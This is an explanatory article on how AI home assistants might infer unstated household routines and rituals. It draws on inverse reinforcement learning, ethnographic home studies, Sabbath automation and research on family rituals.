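# How an AI assistant can infer unstated household routines and rituals

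## What an unstated routine is, and how software learns from behaviour

Every household has routines, the repeated ways in which its members cook, tidy, greet one another and go to bed. A tacit routine is one that people follow without stating it. For example, a family may keep one chair for the grandmother, or leave a chipped cup on the counter when the others go into the cupboard, without explaining either habit to guests. AI assistants for the home, from smart speakers and learning thermostats to robots with arms, work largely from instructions, which leave out most of these routines. Someone who says "Set the table" doesn't usually explain which plates to use for a birthday, who sits where or whether anyone may start before the last person sits down, because the people who live there already know.

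A robot can be good at chores in general without knowing how a particular household does things. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, describes results from the robotics company Figure, whose humanoid robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model that lacked Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, chores that most homes want done in roughly the same way. But a robot that folds towels well may still not know which one is for the dog. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people can teach household robots about their belongings, lists what varies from one user to the next: who owns an object, how others may treat it, what it means to someone emotionally, what that person uses it for, where it belongs and when in the day it is used.

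### Why people leave things unsaid

Part of the reason is limited attention. People who teach a robot cannot concentrate on everything at once, according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), so they supervise some features of a task carefully and leave others underspecified. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup level and never think about how close the arm passes to a person. If the robot treats every detail of the lesson as deliberate, it ends up with a wrongly inferred preference, one that it attributes to someone who does not have it. (A preference is what a person would rather have happen, whether or not they have ever said so.)

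Other things stay unsaid because people cannot put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of a cyclist, who knows how to stay upright but cannot explain how, and may even hold an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that people performing a skill attend to the whole and only rely on the parts, and their performance suffers if they switch their attention to the parts. Recognising a face works the same way. British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but even then the picture was only one clue among others.

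A person can be aware of what they are doing and still have only tacit knowledge of how they do it. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body but cannot state the principles of balance. An observer who studies the movements can identify some of what the skier cannot name. A machine may therefore learn things by watching that it would miss by asking, and a sincere answer may be wrong. Most household routines are easier to explain than balance, though. A parent can usually explain why the hall light stays on at night but has never had a reason to.

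### Routines and rituals

Psychologists who study families distinguish routines from rituals, and the difference affects how much harm an assistant's mistake can do. Fiese, Tomcho, Douglas and colleagues (2002), in *A review of 50 years of research on naturally occurring family routines and rituals*, reviewed 32 publications since Bossard and Boll's founding study of 1950. They defined routines as observable practices and rituals as symbolic representations of collective events. That is, a ritual is a repeated practice that has symbolic or emotional meaning for participants beyond its practical use. Fiese and Howell, in the encyclopedia entry *Family Rituals*, compare the two on communication, commitment and continuity, and also describe what happens when something goes wrong.

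| | Routine | Ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | "This is what needs to be done" | "This is who we are" |
| Commitment | Momentary, with little afterthought | Emotional; people may replay it in memory |
| Continuity | The behaviour repeats | The meaning continues, sometimes across generations |
| Effect of disruption | A hassle | A threat to the group's cohesion |

Their example is the family meal. Deciding who picks up milk on the way home is routine, and nobody thinks about it afterwards. The ritual is the conversation at the table, with its inside jokes and with objects and acts that mean something only to the family. An outside observer does not easily detect these, and neither would a camera in the kitchen. In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Family Rituals*, Chun and Chung (2019) similarly write that observers can often see a routine directly, while a ritual carries a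 meaning for insiders.

One event usually contains both routine and ritual. *Parental Perspectives on Family Mealtimes Related to Gastrostomy Tube Feeding in Children* counts setting the table and preparing vegetables as routine parts of a meal, and reciting a blessing as a symbolic part. A full practical description of an act can still miss its meaning. In an example from *Dual effects of family ritual communication on Chinese adolescents' well-being*, letting an elder sit down and eat first expresses respect and filial piety, but a log of seating times would show only that one person sat down a little earlier than the rest.

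A practice can also change between routine and ritual without looking any different. A textbook from Open Oregon explains that a routine becomes a ritual when people attach symbolic meaning to it. Fiese and Howell describe the opposite, "hollow" rituals that families perform without the feeling. Timing and frequency are the easiest things for a sensor to record, but they are poor guides to whether a practice is a routine or a ritual.

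Mistakes about rituals are therefore harder to repair than mistakes about routines. If an assistant orders milk for the wrong day, someone can go to the shop, but if it throws out a dead parent's cup, the family can't replace it. According to Open Oregon, regular disruption of routines builds up stress even when a family can easily correct each instance, so the small errors of an assistant that runs every day may add up. Open Oregon also notes that some rituals exclude or coerce family members, so an assistant that protects every ritual it finds may be helping whoever imposed it.

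The benefits of routines and rituals are harder to establish. In their review, Fiese and colleagues found that routines and rituals were associated with parenting competence, child adjustment and marital satisfaction. But the evidence is largely correlational, and they noted that researchers had measured routines inconsistently, relied on families who were convenient to recruit and failed to separate direct from indirect effects. A household with steady working hours and little conflict, for example, finds it easier to eat together at six, and those conditions, rather than the shared dinners, may be why its children do well.

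Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Family Routines and Parenting Stress in Families of Children With and Without Intellectual Disabilities* (2026) is a cross-sectional study, meaning that it looked at families at a single point in time. It found an association between parenting stress and how often families carried out their routines. How important parents considered the routines had no significant additional association with stress once the analysis included frequency. *Daily routine disruptions and psychiatric symptoms amid COVID-19* (2024) pooled data on 0.9 million people in 32 countries. The correlation between symptoms and disruption was 0.26 for routines in general (about 7% of the variation), 0.10 for sleep, and not significant for home activities. These findings are a reason to take some care when designing a device that rearranges people's days, but they do not establish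 that changing a household's dinner plans causes harm.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

To learn from behaviour, software needs a formal description of it, which usually has three parts. A state is the situation at a given moment: dinner is over and the cup is on the counter. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as putting the cup away or leaving it out. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the person values it (many versions score the action too). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) note that chess suits this method because a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. There is no such set of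 scores for what people do in a kitchen.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL uses demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of a person's behaviour. Most methods repeat a loop, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Typically, the program guesses a reward function, computes how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess. If the first guess puts a high value on a clear counter, for example, the program predicts that the cup goes into the cupboard every night. If the recordings show the cup staying out, the program raises the reward for "cup on the counter" and repeats the loop until its predictions roughly match the recordings.

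A simpler method is to copy what people did in the same situation. Copying may be enough for a fixed routine in an unchanging kitchen, but it fails when circumstances change. Suppose a parent always leaves a child's cup beside the sink, and one day a plumber's tools cover the spot. A robot that only copies has no example to follow, but one that has inferred that the parent wants the cup within the child's reach can use a low shelf. The largest published application of this kind of inference that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A home provides only a few weeks of data from a handful of people, and several reward functions may fit their behaviour equally well.

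Ng and Russell's original formulation assumed optimal behaviour, and people are not that consistent. Most later methods assume instead that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, but not always, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. For a single choice with no later consequences, the probability of option *a* is

P(a) = exp(value of a) / (sum of exp(value) over all the options)

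or, more briefly, P(a) is proportional to exp(value of a). If leaving the cup out is worth 2 more to someone than putting it away, the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. The person leaves the cup out about 88% of the time and puts it away about 12% of the time.

Inference uses the same rule in reverse. If a program has seen the cup left out on 88 of 100 evenings, it takes the natural logarithm of 88/12, which is about 2, as an estimate of how much more the person values having the cup there than not. The calculation gives only the difference between the two values, so values of 2 and 0 give the same prediction as values of 102 and 100.

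*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the rule to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Its version multiplies the values by a "rationality parameter". When the parameter is zero, choices are random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the best option. The cup example sets it to 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the Boltzmann rule adds no further assumptions for a modeller who assumes only that a person's choices are good enough on average, and that it is the only rule that does so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the rule is useful but argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of their limitations.

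Some IRL methods treat the 12% as error, meaning that the person wanted the cup out and slipped. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, use the same formula but assume that the person chose correctly every time, for reasons the observer could not see. For example, guests may have been coming on those twelve evenings. The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but an assistant that assumes the person slipped will leave the chipped cup out even when guests are coming.

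### Detecting, interpreting and deciding

A system that learns a household's routines must detect a regularity, infer its purpose, and decide whether to act on it, ask about it or leave it alone. It may do one of these tasks well and the others badly.

Detecting a regularity means showing that something happens more often, or in a more fixed order, than chance would explain. With enough data, this is mostly counting. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that watched a user do their share of making a pizza and modelled their preferred order of steps without being told it. A real regularity can still mislead, since a family that eats at seven every weekday may do so because of the bus timetable rather than because they prefer that time.

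To infer the purpose of a routine, software needs a hypothesis about what people value, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to form it. A chipped cup might sit in the same place every night because someone takes a pill with it at bedtime, or because it belonged to a grandfather who has died. These explanations have different implications only when something changes. Replacing the cup with a new one would be harmless if it is just used for the pill, but hurtful if it was the grandfather's.

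The right action depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on how confident the assistant is. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a family would like the counter cleared, and clearing it correctly is worth 1. If a mistake is only a hassle and subtracts 2, acting gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. If a mistake disrupts a ritual and subtracts 20, acting loses 1.1 on average. Asking first subtracts 0.3 for the interruption, so it gains 0.6 on average in both cases. Confidence of 90% is therefore enough for acting on a routine but far too low for interfering with a ritual. If the family would dislike the question so much that asking subtracts more than 0.9, it is best to leave the counter alone when a mistake could disrupt a ritual.

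Good questions reduce that burden. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot works out which features its teacher neglected, then asks the teacher to compare two movements that differ only in those features. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) is more cautious with underspecified instructions. It prompts a language model to make no biased assumptions about what the user intends, and to treat left- and right-handedness as equally likely. That is sensible with a stranger, but with someone the system has watched for a year, it would discard everything the system had learned.

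Researchers have also begun to test proactive assistance, which is help given before anyone asks for it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, includes situations where the robot must decide whether to step in without being asked. Another item gives the robot a house rule that it must knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. The robot only has to apply this rule, but in most homes nobody has written it down.

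*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to simulate a person whose robot has just moved something contrary to that person's plan. The simulated person may correct the robot, go along with what it did or skip the planned step, and is told to move objects in whatever way takes the least effort. That is a fair guess at what people do about a laptop on the wrong table, but it suits rituals badly, because someone who sets out a late husband's cup every evening is not trying to save effort. Real people who let a robot's choice stand to avoid walking across the room create another problem for any system that learns from their behaviour, because their inaction looks the same as approval in its records.

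## A knock on the door: routines observed in five households

A researcher from Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge spent a year taking part in the daily lives of five households, usually for several weeks each. This kind of long, close observation of people in their own setting is called ethnography. The researcher wrote down what people did, including things they did not think worth mentioning. *Unremarkable Computing* (Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues, 2002) describes three of the routines the researcher found.

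The team wanted to know how computers might fit into the home, an aim they took from the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who hoped for machines that suited people's lives so well that people would use them without thinking. They had not planned to study routines, but once inside the homes they were struck by how much depended on them. People who worked from home arranged their paid work around breakfast and the school run because, unlike breakfast, the work could happen at almost any time of day.

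### The knock

Christine and Louise, as the researchers call them, are sisters-in-law who live next door to each other and have children at the same school. At three o'clock one afternoon, Christine was locking up and putting away some shopping when someone knocked. She half opened the front door without looking to see who was there, said nothing, and went back to the living room to finish what she was doing. When she came out, Louise was already walking slowly up the street. Christine joined her, said something about the heat, and they went on to the school together.

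Louise knocked and walked away, and Christine opened the door and turned her back. This would be rude between strangers, but neither woman took offence. Whoever leaves first knocks on the other's door and sets off, and the other comes if she is ready. The half-open door means "I heard you". The women had never discussed the routine. They had noticed they were leaving at the same time, and the arrangement "just evolved".

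Louise knocked on Christine's door at 3 p.m. only to say she was leaving. A sensor on the door would record the knock, but people usually knock to bring someone to the door or to be let in, so a smart doorbell would probably announce a caller, detect nobody on the step and log a missed visit. Tolmie and colleagues consider a similar door, one that records who called or shows whether anyone is behind it, and conclude that it would offer the two women nothing.

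More data from the same sensor would help a little. The knock has this meaning at about three o'clock on school days, and on a Saturday it would mean something else. A program could learn that much by counting. But on another afternoon both women came out of their front doors at the same moment, Christine said "That was good timing", and they walked off without a knock. They walked to school together just as they had on the day of the knock, but a sensor on the door does not record that, so a program that had learned to expect a knock at three would mark the routine as failed.

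In terms of reward functions, the women value the walk, and knocking makes it more likely, so a knock is worthwhile only when the other woman is not already outside. If a program attached the reward to the knock itself, it would predict that the women knock on each other's doors even after they have met on the pavement. The days without a knock are therefore very useful to inverse reinforcement learning, because they distinguish the two explanations. To use them, though, the program would need to be able to represent "walking together" and to observe the street as well as the house.

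The researchers inferred what the knock meant and do not quote either woman on it. They describe two afternoons in detail but do not say how many others there were. The behaviour supports their interpretation well enough, since a caller who wanted to come in would have waited.

### An alarm clock and a coffee shop

Lucie, a freelance translator, is paid by the word and starts work at about six, before her two children get up. At seven one morning an alarm went off in a child's bedroom upstairs. Lucie kept typing. She had been commenting on all sorts of things to the researcher beside her, but she did not mention the alarm. She finished her passage, switched off the monitor, said "it's been an hour" and drank her coffee. Then she went to the foot of the stairs and called good morning to the children.

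The family's morning depends on this alarm, which gets the children out of bed and lets Lucie know when to call them. A program that judged a sound's importance by how people react to it would rank the alarm very low. Tolmie and colleagues call such events "nodal". They suggest that if the alarm failed one day, people would notice and want to know why, though the researchers did not see this happen. They also use the example against designers who took Weiser's "invisible" computing to mean devices that are small, quiet or hidden. The alarm clock is loud, but the family has stopped remarking on it because they use it every day.

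Other homes have nodal events too. Crabtree and Rodden, whose study of household mail is discussed below, quote a family from earlier research who put their coats on and leave for work as soon as the soap opera *Neighbours* ends. Someone who saw only the family's viewing data might infer that they liked the programme and miss that they used its ending as a cue to leave.

The coffee-shop example involves somebody else's routine. Michael, a graphic designer who works from home, needed a farm shop's new opening times for a poster, but John, the owner, was not answering his phone. It was a quarter to ten, and Michael knew that John usually had a coffee round the corner before opening at ten, so he walked there and found him at the counter. Michael knew about the habit because he went to the same coffee shop.

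Of the three routines, this is the easiest for a machine to learn. It consists of a person, a place and a time, all of which a phone could record, and Michael did not need to know why John went there. Tolmie and colleagues point out that people need an appropriate motive for taking an interest in someone else's routine. Michael's motive was that he had a poster to finish. An assistant that knows where everyone in a family is at a quarter to ten would need an equally good reason to tell anyone.

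### Supporting a routine without interrupting it

Routines save people from having to explain themselves, and technology that supports a routine may take this benefit away. Tolmie and colleagues warn that marking out the actions in a routine could itself disrupt it. Suppose Christine's phone lit up each afternoon with the message "Louise is leaving. Will you join her?" At present, if Christine is busy, she does not come out, and Louise walks on. With the message, she would have to accept or decline, and she might feel she needed an excuse to decline.

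The researchers had in mind the attempts by developers of office software in the late 1970s and early 1980s to automate clerical procedures. Field studies by Lucy Suchman and others showed that supposedly repetitive office work took skill, negotiation and constant decisions. When the software enforced a written procedure, staff had to carry it out rather than use it as a guide.

Tolmie and colleagues accept programs that look for patterns in behaviour and programs that ask users to describe what they do, as long as designers distinguish doing a routine from describing it. They describe routines as "knowable, teachable and breachable", and note that people learn about one another's by watching and by being told. People always describe a routine for somebody and for some purpose, which affects what they mention, and they have to stop what they are doing to describe it. How disruptive a question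 is therefore depends heavily on when it is asked. Christine could probably explain the knock over a cup of tea in the evening, but answering the same question at three o'clock would make her late.

The paper ends with proposals for designers. One is to help with the action rather than add functions to the object. The researchers imagine a door that changes the television channel whenever someone knocks, which would change what knocking means even if it were easy to learn. Another is to look for nodal events, such as the alarm or the knock, and ask whether they are good moments for a system to detect or to step in. The researchers suggest that people might mind an intervention less at those points than elsewhere, but they leave the question open. They built nothing, and say that a great deal of research is needed to get from their examples to an actual design.

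### Messages on the kitchen table

Household members also coordinate through where they put things. *Domestic Routines and Design for the Home* (Crabtree and Rodden, 2004) draws on material from 22 family homes across England. Sixteen of the families allowed up to five cameras in their homes for at least ten consecutive days a year over two years. Three households then spent a week filming and logging their own letters, calls and emails.

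Whoever picks up the post sorts it. A letter for one person might go at their place at the kitchen table or outside their bedroom door. A bill due soon goes at the front of the table, or next to a bag someone takes with them every morning, and anything that can wait goes to the back. The others can see what needs doing without being told. Appointment cards, concert tickets and school term dates go on a noticeboard, which serves as a family calendar.

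Crabtree and Rodden distinguish places where mail is kept, places where people use it, and places where they display it for others to act on. A kitchen table can be all three at different times of day. These places also differ between homes, so a bill may go on the table in one house and on a hall trolley in another.

A tidying robot could easily damage such a system. If it gathered the papers into a neat pile at the back of the table, the table would look tidier, but the robot would have changed the papers' meaning from "pay this" to "this can wait". But people arrange their mail so that others will see it, which makes its position easier to learn from than a knock whose meaning only two people share. Crabtree and Rodden suggest, but did not test, a system that learns how a household deals with bills and reminds the bill-payer as they leave for work.

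Mail is only a small part of what people handle at home. For *A Day in the Life of Things in the Home*, Crabtree and Tolmie (2016) recorded everything they and their families touched in their two homes. The recording sessions, which their relatives found deeply irritating, were spread over a week and together made up one day. Crabtree and Tolmie counted 228 objects and 1,991 separate interactions in one home, and 299 objects and 2,494 interactions in the other, but thought these totals might be far too low.

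In one of these homes, a spoon in the sink at a certain time of day shows that someone has fed the cat. A camera can identify the spoon and a robot can wash it, but someone may well feed the cat again because the spoon is no longer there. Crabtree and Tolmie argue that a list of which objects moved, and where, does not show what people are doing. But they also think that the combination of objects, places and times could help a machine work this out, since family members rely on the same clues.

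### When people want to notice

Petersen (2004), in *Remarkable Computing*, argued that the ideal of unnoticed technology is too narrow for the home, though not wrong. She began with the knock on the door. In her view, Tolmie and colleagues concentrated on the moment of coordination and missed what came after it. The women coordinate so that they can enjoy each other's company, which makes the trip less routine.

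An assistant that assumed the aim was to get the children home might suggest that the mothers take turns collecting both, which would halve the walking but leave each of them to do it alone. Tolmie and colleagues had themselves written that the women really wanted to walk together, so the two papers disagree less about the knock than about what designers should build. Neither paper asked the women whether the walk had become a small ritual for them.

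Petersen also argues that people have to learn to use a technology before it becomes unremarkable, just as they have to learn to ride a bicycle. She describes a couple who bought a television with surround sound and a built-in recorder, and were visited by researchers over six months. The husband kept the manuals by his bed but never managed to record the programmes he wanted, and eventually asked his son to do it. Petersen concludes that a new device should show people what it can do and help them learn to use it. This example is weaker than her point about the walk, because anyone would consider a confusing remote control a fault, and Tolmie and colleagues also say that things become unremarkable only through use. But it does count against an assistant that works out a family's habits silently, since the family would have no way to learn what it was doing.

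She adds that families want some things to stay in view. As photographs, calendars and school notes move onto computers, they disappear from the walls where people used to come across them. *ELLA* (2026), a trial of a home robot that helps young children with language, supports her point. It found that most families kept the robot in a shared space such as the living room, partly as a reminder to use it. Parents who had to bring it out sometimes forgot. However, the rigid way families had to interact with the robot did not fit their routines, and one parent described evenings of a quick dinner followed by swimming.

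People sometimes value the attention a routine requires. For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues interviewed 46 parents and children from 21 Taiwanese families about how they use energy at home. Parents repeatedly reminded their children to turn off the lights, and several found it exhausting. An automatic switch would save the same electricity, but eighteen parents described thrift as a virtue their families pass down, and the reminders are one way they teach it. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that designers preserve some of these moments instead of automating all of them.

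### Sensors and schedules in later homes

By the 2010s, researchers could test how much cheap sensors would reveal about household life. For *This has to be the cats* (2016), Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues put motion, temperature, humidity, light and electricity sensors in three British homes for two months, then went through the graphs with the residents. All three homes belonged to members of the research project, so the participants were unusually willing.

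The graphs made little sense without the residents' explanations. One kitchen turned cold on certain days because the husband, Andrew, left the door open while he worked in the garage. In another home, the graphs showed movement at noon, when everyone was out, and the couple decided it had to be the cats after discussing where and when they slept. Residents could also be wrong. Andrew attributed a rise in bathroom humidity to his long showers until his wife, Connie, pointed out that he had been away that day. An assistant that asks people about their routines will sometimes get a confident answer that its own records contradict.

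These sensors were simple, and a current AI model with a camera could easily spot a cat. But better sensing would not solve the other problem the study found, that the data exposed family members to one another. Connie discovered that Andrew showers with the light on in daylight, and he had to explain that it makes him feel awake. A mother in another home realised that she could now see when each of her children had used the toilet, and spoke of "a sense of invasion". The 2002 warning was about drawing attention to routines by supporting them, but in these homes just recording them had that effect.

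Christine and Louise also wanted the same thing, an advantage many households lack. In one of the Taiwanese families, Brandon set the water heater's maximum to 42°C, and his wife Ashley raised it to 50°C in winter. He turned it back down, and she sometimes found the water cold after she had undressed. Eventually she gave in and got used to adjusting it before each shower. Software that modeled the household as a single Boltzmann-rational person would interpret these changes as one person wavering between two temperatures, and might settle on 46°C, which neither had chosen. Even a program that correctly learned the final pattern would be learning the result of Ashley backing down.

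Fixed schedules also caused trouble. Brandon put the air conditioner in their daughter's room on a timer, but the time she falls asleep varies, so Ashley waits until she is asleep and then sets the shut-off by hand. When Ashley forgets, Brandon messages her the next morning. In another family, a grandmother who prefers wall switches turned the air conditioner off by hand, so it did not start at its next scheduled time. An energy-saving program might well switch off the living-room television that a third family leaves on at night because their son is afraid of the dark and likes to sense that the others are nearby.

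None of this equipment was broken. *From Rights to Rites* (2026), a study of how designers manage people's expectations of smart-home AI, argues that in many failures of AI in the home, the system also behaves as its makers intended, but people still find it intrusive or disrespectful. The Taiwanese evidence comes from interviews, so it consists of descriptions of routines and has the limits that Tolmie and colleagues identified. But it covers far more families than the original five, and parents and children often gave different accounts of the same arrangement.

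Research on sensing has paid much less attention to purposes than to activities. *Routine Computing* (Pavlov, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 studies, published up to August 2025, of software that detects or models daily routines. It places only four in its category for intention and intrinsic motivation, and lists the gap between recognising an activity and knowing its purpose among the field's persistent problems. The search covered two computing libraries and excluded studies of robots' own behaviour, so it may have missed work published elsewhere on inferring preferences.

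## Sabbath automation: when a routine is a ritual

In many Orthodox Jewish homes, nobody touches a light switch between Friday evening and Saturday night. Electricity sensors would reveal this pattern within a few weeks, but they wouldn't show that the family is keeping the Sabbath, or that it matters who or what turns on the lights. In *Sabbath Day Home Automation* (2007), Woodruff, Augustin and Foucault studied 20 American families who had automated their homes for the Sabbath. Some had used automation for decades, while researchers at the time mostly studied smart homes in purpose-built laboratories.

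The researchers visited 13 homes around New York and 7 around San Francisco in December 2005 and May 2006. They interviewed 29 people, looked at the equipment, and stayed overnight with one family for the Sabbath. Most households were Modern Orthodox, some were Ultra-Orthodox, and a few belonged to the less strict Conservative movement. None of the researchers was an Orthodox Jew. They recruited through Jewish mailing lists, online forums, a newspaper and a developer of expensive automation systems, so the participants had chosen automation and mostly liked it. Their accounts are useful for understanding what the practice means to those who keep it, but not for estimating how common it is.

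### The rule and the timers

The Sabbath lasts about 25 hours. Halacha, the body of Jewish religious law, forbids 39 activities during it, including sowing, baking and kindling a fire. Rabbis have applied these prohibitions to modern life, and they seem to agree that nobody may switch an electrical device on or off, although they give different reasons, one being that it resembles lighting or putting out a fire. Luke, a participant, said that flicking a switch takes no work but still demonstrates mastery over the world, which people give up for the day.

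The rule covers what people do during the Sabbath, but not the later effects of something they did on Friday afternoon, so many rabbis permit timers. Luke compared timers to the sun, which kept rising while God rested. But a person who walks past a motion sensor during the Sabbath turns a lamp on or off, so families have to disable the sensors before it begins.

Nine of the homes used a handful of plug-in timers. Six used X10, which sends commands to devices through the household wiring, and five had an expensive system that follows the Jewish calendar. One of these expensive systems sends about 5,500 on and off signals to 175 devices over a three-day holiday. Families also often left the bathroom light on for the whole Sabbath because they could not predict when they would need it. Lisa's family had taken the bulb out of the refrigerator so that opening the door would not turn on a light,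 which she called "anti-automated".

### Giving up control

These families valued having less control over their homes for a day, whereas designers of smart homes usually aim to give people more. Once the Sabbath began, they could not change the schedule and so had no reason to think about it. Leah found this difficult at first but came to see it as a lesson in living with what you have. When the lights did the wrong thing, people tried to accept it calmly. Nathan, who set up his own lighting, said that if it failed, that was what God wanted. The Taiwanese parents whom Hong and colleagues interviewed found it a nuisance when a timer did not adjust to their daughter's changing bedtime, but the Sabbath families allowed generous margins in their schedules and put up with the remaining errors.

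They also described the Sabbath as a rest from technology, often before the researchers asked about it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Talia stopped going to work and watched television news continuously. Religious law required her to turn it off for Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish new year, and after two days without it she went back to work. Woodruff and colleagues suggest that an outside rule that a whole community keeps probably works better than a private resolution. The timers helped with the lights and the food, although Lisa said most of the Sabbath would happen without them.

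Over the years, the automation itself became part of the ritual. Reuben grew up with lights that went off on a timer, and said this added to the feeling of the day. Stuart had used timers in the same house for more than thirty years and was reluctant to change anything, even to get better features. On Yom Kippur, a day of fasting, Daniel comes home from synagogue and finds every light on except the one in the dining room. The dark room reminds him not to eat. An assistant that had learned which lights he usually wants would probably turn that one on too.

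### What a learning assistant would get wrong

An assistant that adapts to movement could cause the people it serves to break the Sabbath. If it had learned that someone crosses the hall at ten and likes the light on, it would light the hall on Friday night too, and that person would be operating a lamp by walking. It might also detect that the light in an empty bathroom was on at three in the morning. Turning it off would save a little electricity but leave the bathroom dark until Saturday night, because the family would not switch the light back on during the Sabbath.

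Asking during the Sabbath would not work either, because answering a phone or a speaker would mean using a device, so the assistant would have to ask before sunset on Friday. The designers and developers interviewed for *From Rights to Rites* described protecting people's autonomy by limiting what a system may do, making its actions reversible and asking explicit permission. On the Sabbath, a family cannot reverse an action or give permission, so the limits must be set beforehand.

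The lack of corrections also misleads a system that learns from behaviour. Suppose a family values a lit living room 2 units more than a dark one. The Boltzmann rule then predicts that someone sitting in the dark will switch on the lamp about 88% of the time. If the timer fails on three Fridays, the predicted chance that nobody touches the lamp on any of them is less than 0.2%. When that happens, a program that scores only the state of the room will probably infer that the family likes the dark on Fridays, and may start turning the lamp off for them.

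A reward function that also scores actions avoids this mistake. If touching the switch on the Sabbath subtracts 10, turning on the lamp is worth 2 − 10 = −8 compared with leaving it off. The odds of someone doing it are exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000, even though the family would like the light. Both explanations fit what happens on Friday night, but the assistant can tell them apart on Friday afternoon, when somebody resets the timer so that the lamp will come on.

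Holiday routines are harder to infer because they are rare. In homes with the calendar-based system, the dairy oven may come on only once a year, for the festival of Shavuot. A program that learned from behaviour would need several years to detect the pattern, and might well treat the first occasion as a mistake. The developer, whom the researchers call Mr Herschel, instead held long planning sessions with each family and came to know their lives closely. Some families thought of the system as Mr Herschel himself. When the lights went out during a late workout, Aleksei decided that "he" was probably right and it was time to stop.

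It is less clear whether an assistant may watch on the Sabbath and use what it learns to adjust the following week's schedule. Nothing switches on at the time, but a person's movements still affect a device later. The families' reasoning about timers does not settle this, so they would probably want to ask a rabbi. A cautiously designed assistant would stop learning and adapting before sunset on Friday and run only the schedule the family has set. Some ovens already have a Sabbath mode that disables their automatic shut-off.

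### Who performs the act

Jacobs, Changede and Gradinar (2024) point out in *Mindful Automation* that Sabbath systems take over practical jobs and leave the ritual to the family. They contrast this with the *Lakshmi jhadu*, a grass broom that women in rural Indian households use to sweep the courtyard and porch each morning. The broom is associated with the goddess of wealth, and sweeping is a way of welcoming prosperity. A robot vacuum could leave the porch just as clean, but nobody would have welcomed prosperity. Automating an act can therefore remove its meaning even when the practical result is the same. Jacobs and colleagues argue this without having studied a household that had made the change.

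The two cases call for opposite behaviour from a machine. A timer helps on the Sabbath because it matters that a person does not operate the light, whereas a robot would get in the way of the sweeping, which matters because a person does it. An assistant could not infer this difference from a list of chores such as "light the hall" and "clean the porch".

Some experimental evidence suggests that taking part matters. In *Rituals Enhance Consumption*, Vohs, Wang and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 students either to make lemonade in a fixed sequence or to watch an experimenter do it. The sequence was to add half the powder and half the water, stir, wait 30 seconds, and repeat with the rest. Those who made the drink rated its flavour 4.55 out of 7 on average, against 3.75 for those who watched, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations (*d* = 0.65). Random assignment supports a causal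 claim, but the sample was small and the result only just reached statistical significance. The students who performed the ritual had also made their own drink, which may alone explain their higher ratings.

*Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) asked a similar question about AI and religious practice. Eight young Korean Christians kept prayer diaries for two weeks, and 21 people then discussed four imagined AI systems. One of these, Daily Thankful, would search a person's messages, photographs and posts each day for things to thank God for. One participant objected that such a prayer is meant for looking back over the day quietly and alone. Even so, 14 of the 21 said they would be inclined to use it, more than for any other system. People may want an assistant's help even when they believe it takes something away from the practice.

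One of the diarists had tried a real ChatGPT-based system that wrote complete prayers for him. He found it unsatisfying because it left him no time to think, and he preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. But another participant said that an AI that kept asking about her prayers would feel like an interviewer. The four systems did not exist, so most of this evidence is about how people expected to feel.

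### The same dinner with and without a meaning

Research on family holidays gives little support to the idea that an assistant could learn a list of reliably meaningful acts and leave them alone. *Family Rituals Improve the Holidays* (Sezer, Norton and colleagues, 2016) reports three online surveys of 1,098 adults in total. Participants said whether their family had a ritual on the holiday, whether they had spent it with their family, and how much they had enjoyed it on a scale from 1 to 7.

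| Holiday | People surveyed | Enjoyment with family, no ritual | Enjoyment with family and a ritual | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 140 | 4.92 | 5.99 | 0.88 |
| New Year's Eve | 152 | 4.52 | 6.12 | 1.19 |
| Easter, questions about rituals first | 806 across both orders | 5.00 | 6.06 | 0.86 |
| Easter, questions about enjoyment first | 806 across both orders | 5.10 | 5.44 | 0.23 |

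People with family rituals enjoyed all three holidays more, but these results do not show that the rituals were the cause, because nobody assigned families to have a ritual or not. Sezer and colleagues acknowledge that families with rituals may well have been closer to begin with, and call for experiments and studies that follow families over time. They randomised only the order of the questions in the Easter study. Describing a ritual first made the gap in enjoyment much larger, so part of the effect in the first two studies may have come from reminding people of their rituals just before they rated the day.

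The kind of ritual made little difference. At Christmas and Easter, enjoyment did not differ significantly between people who described a family dinner, a religious service or any other type. On New Year's Eve, the only exception was making resolutions, which people enjoyed less, but only four people had named it. The Christmas comparison is weak because some groups were tiny, such as the one for playing games, which had about five people. The Easter result is more convincing because that study included 327 people with a ritual.

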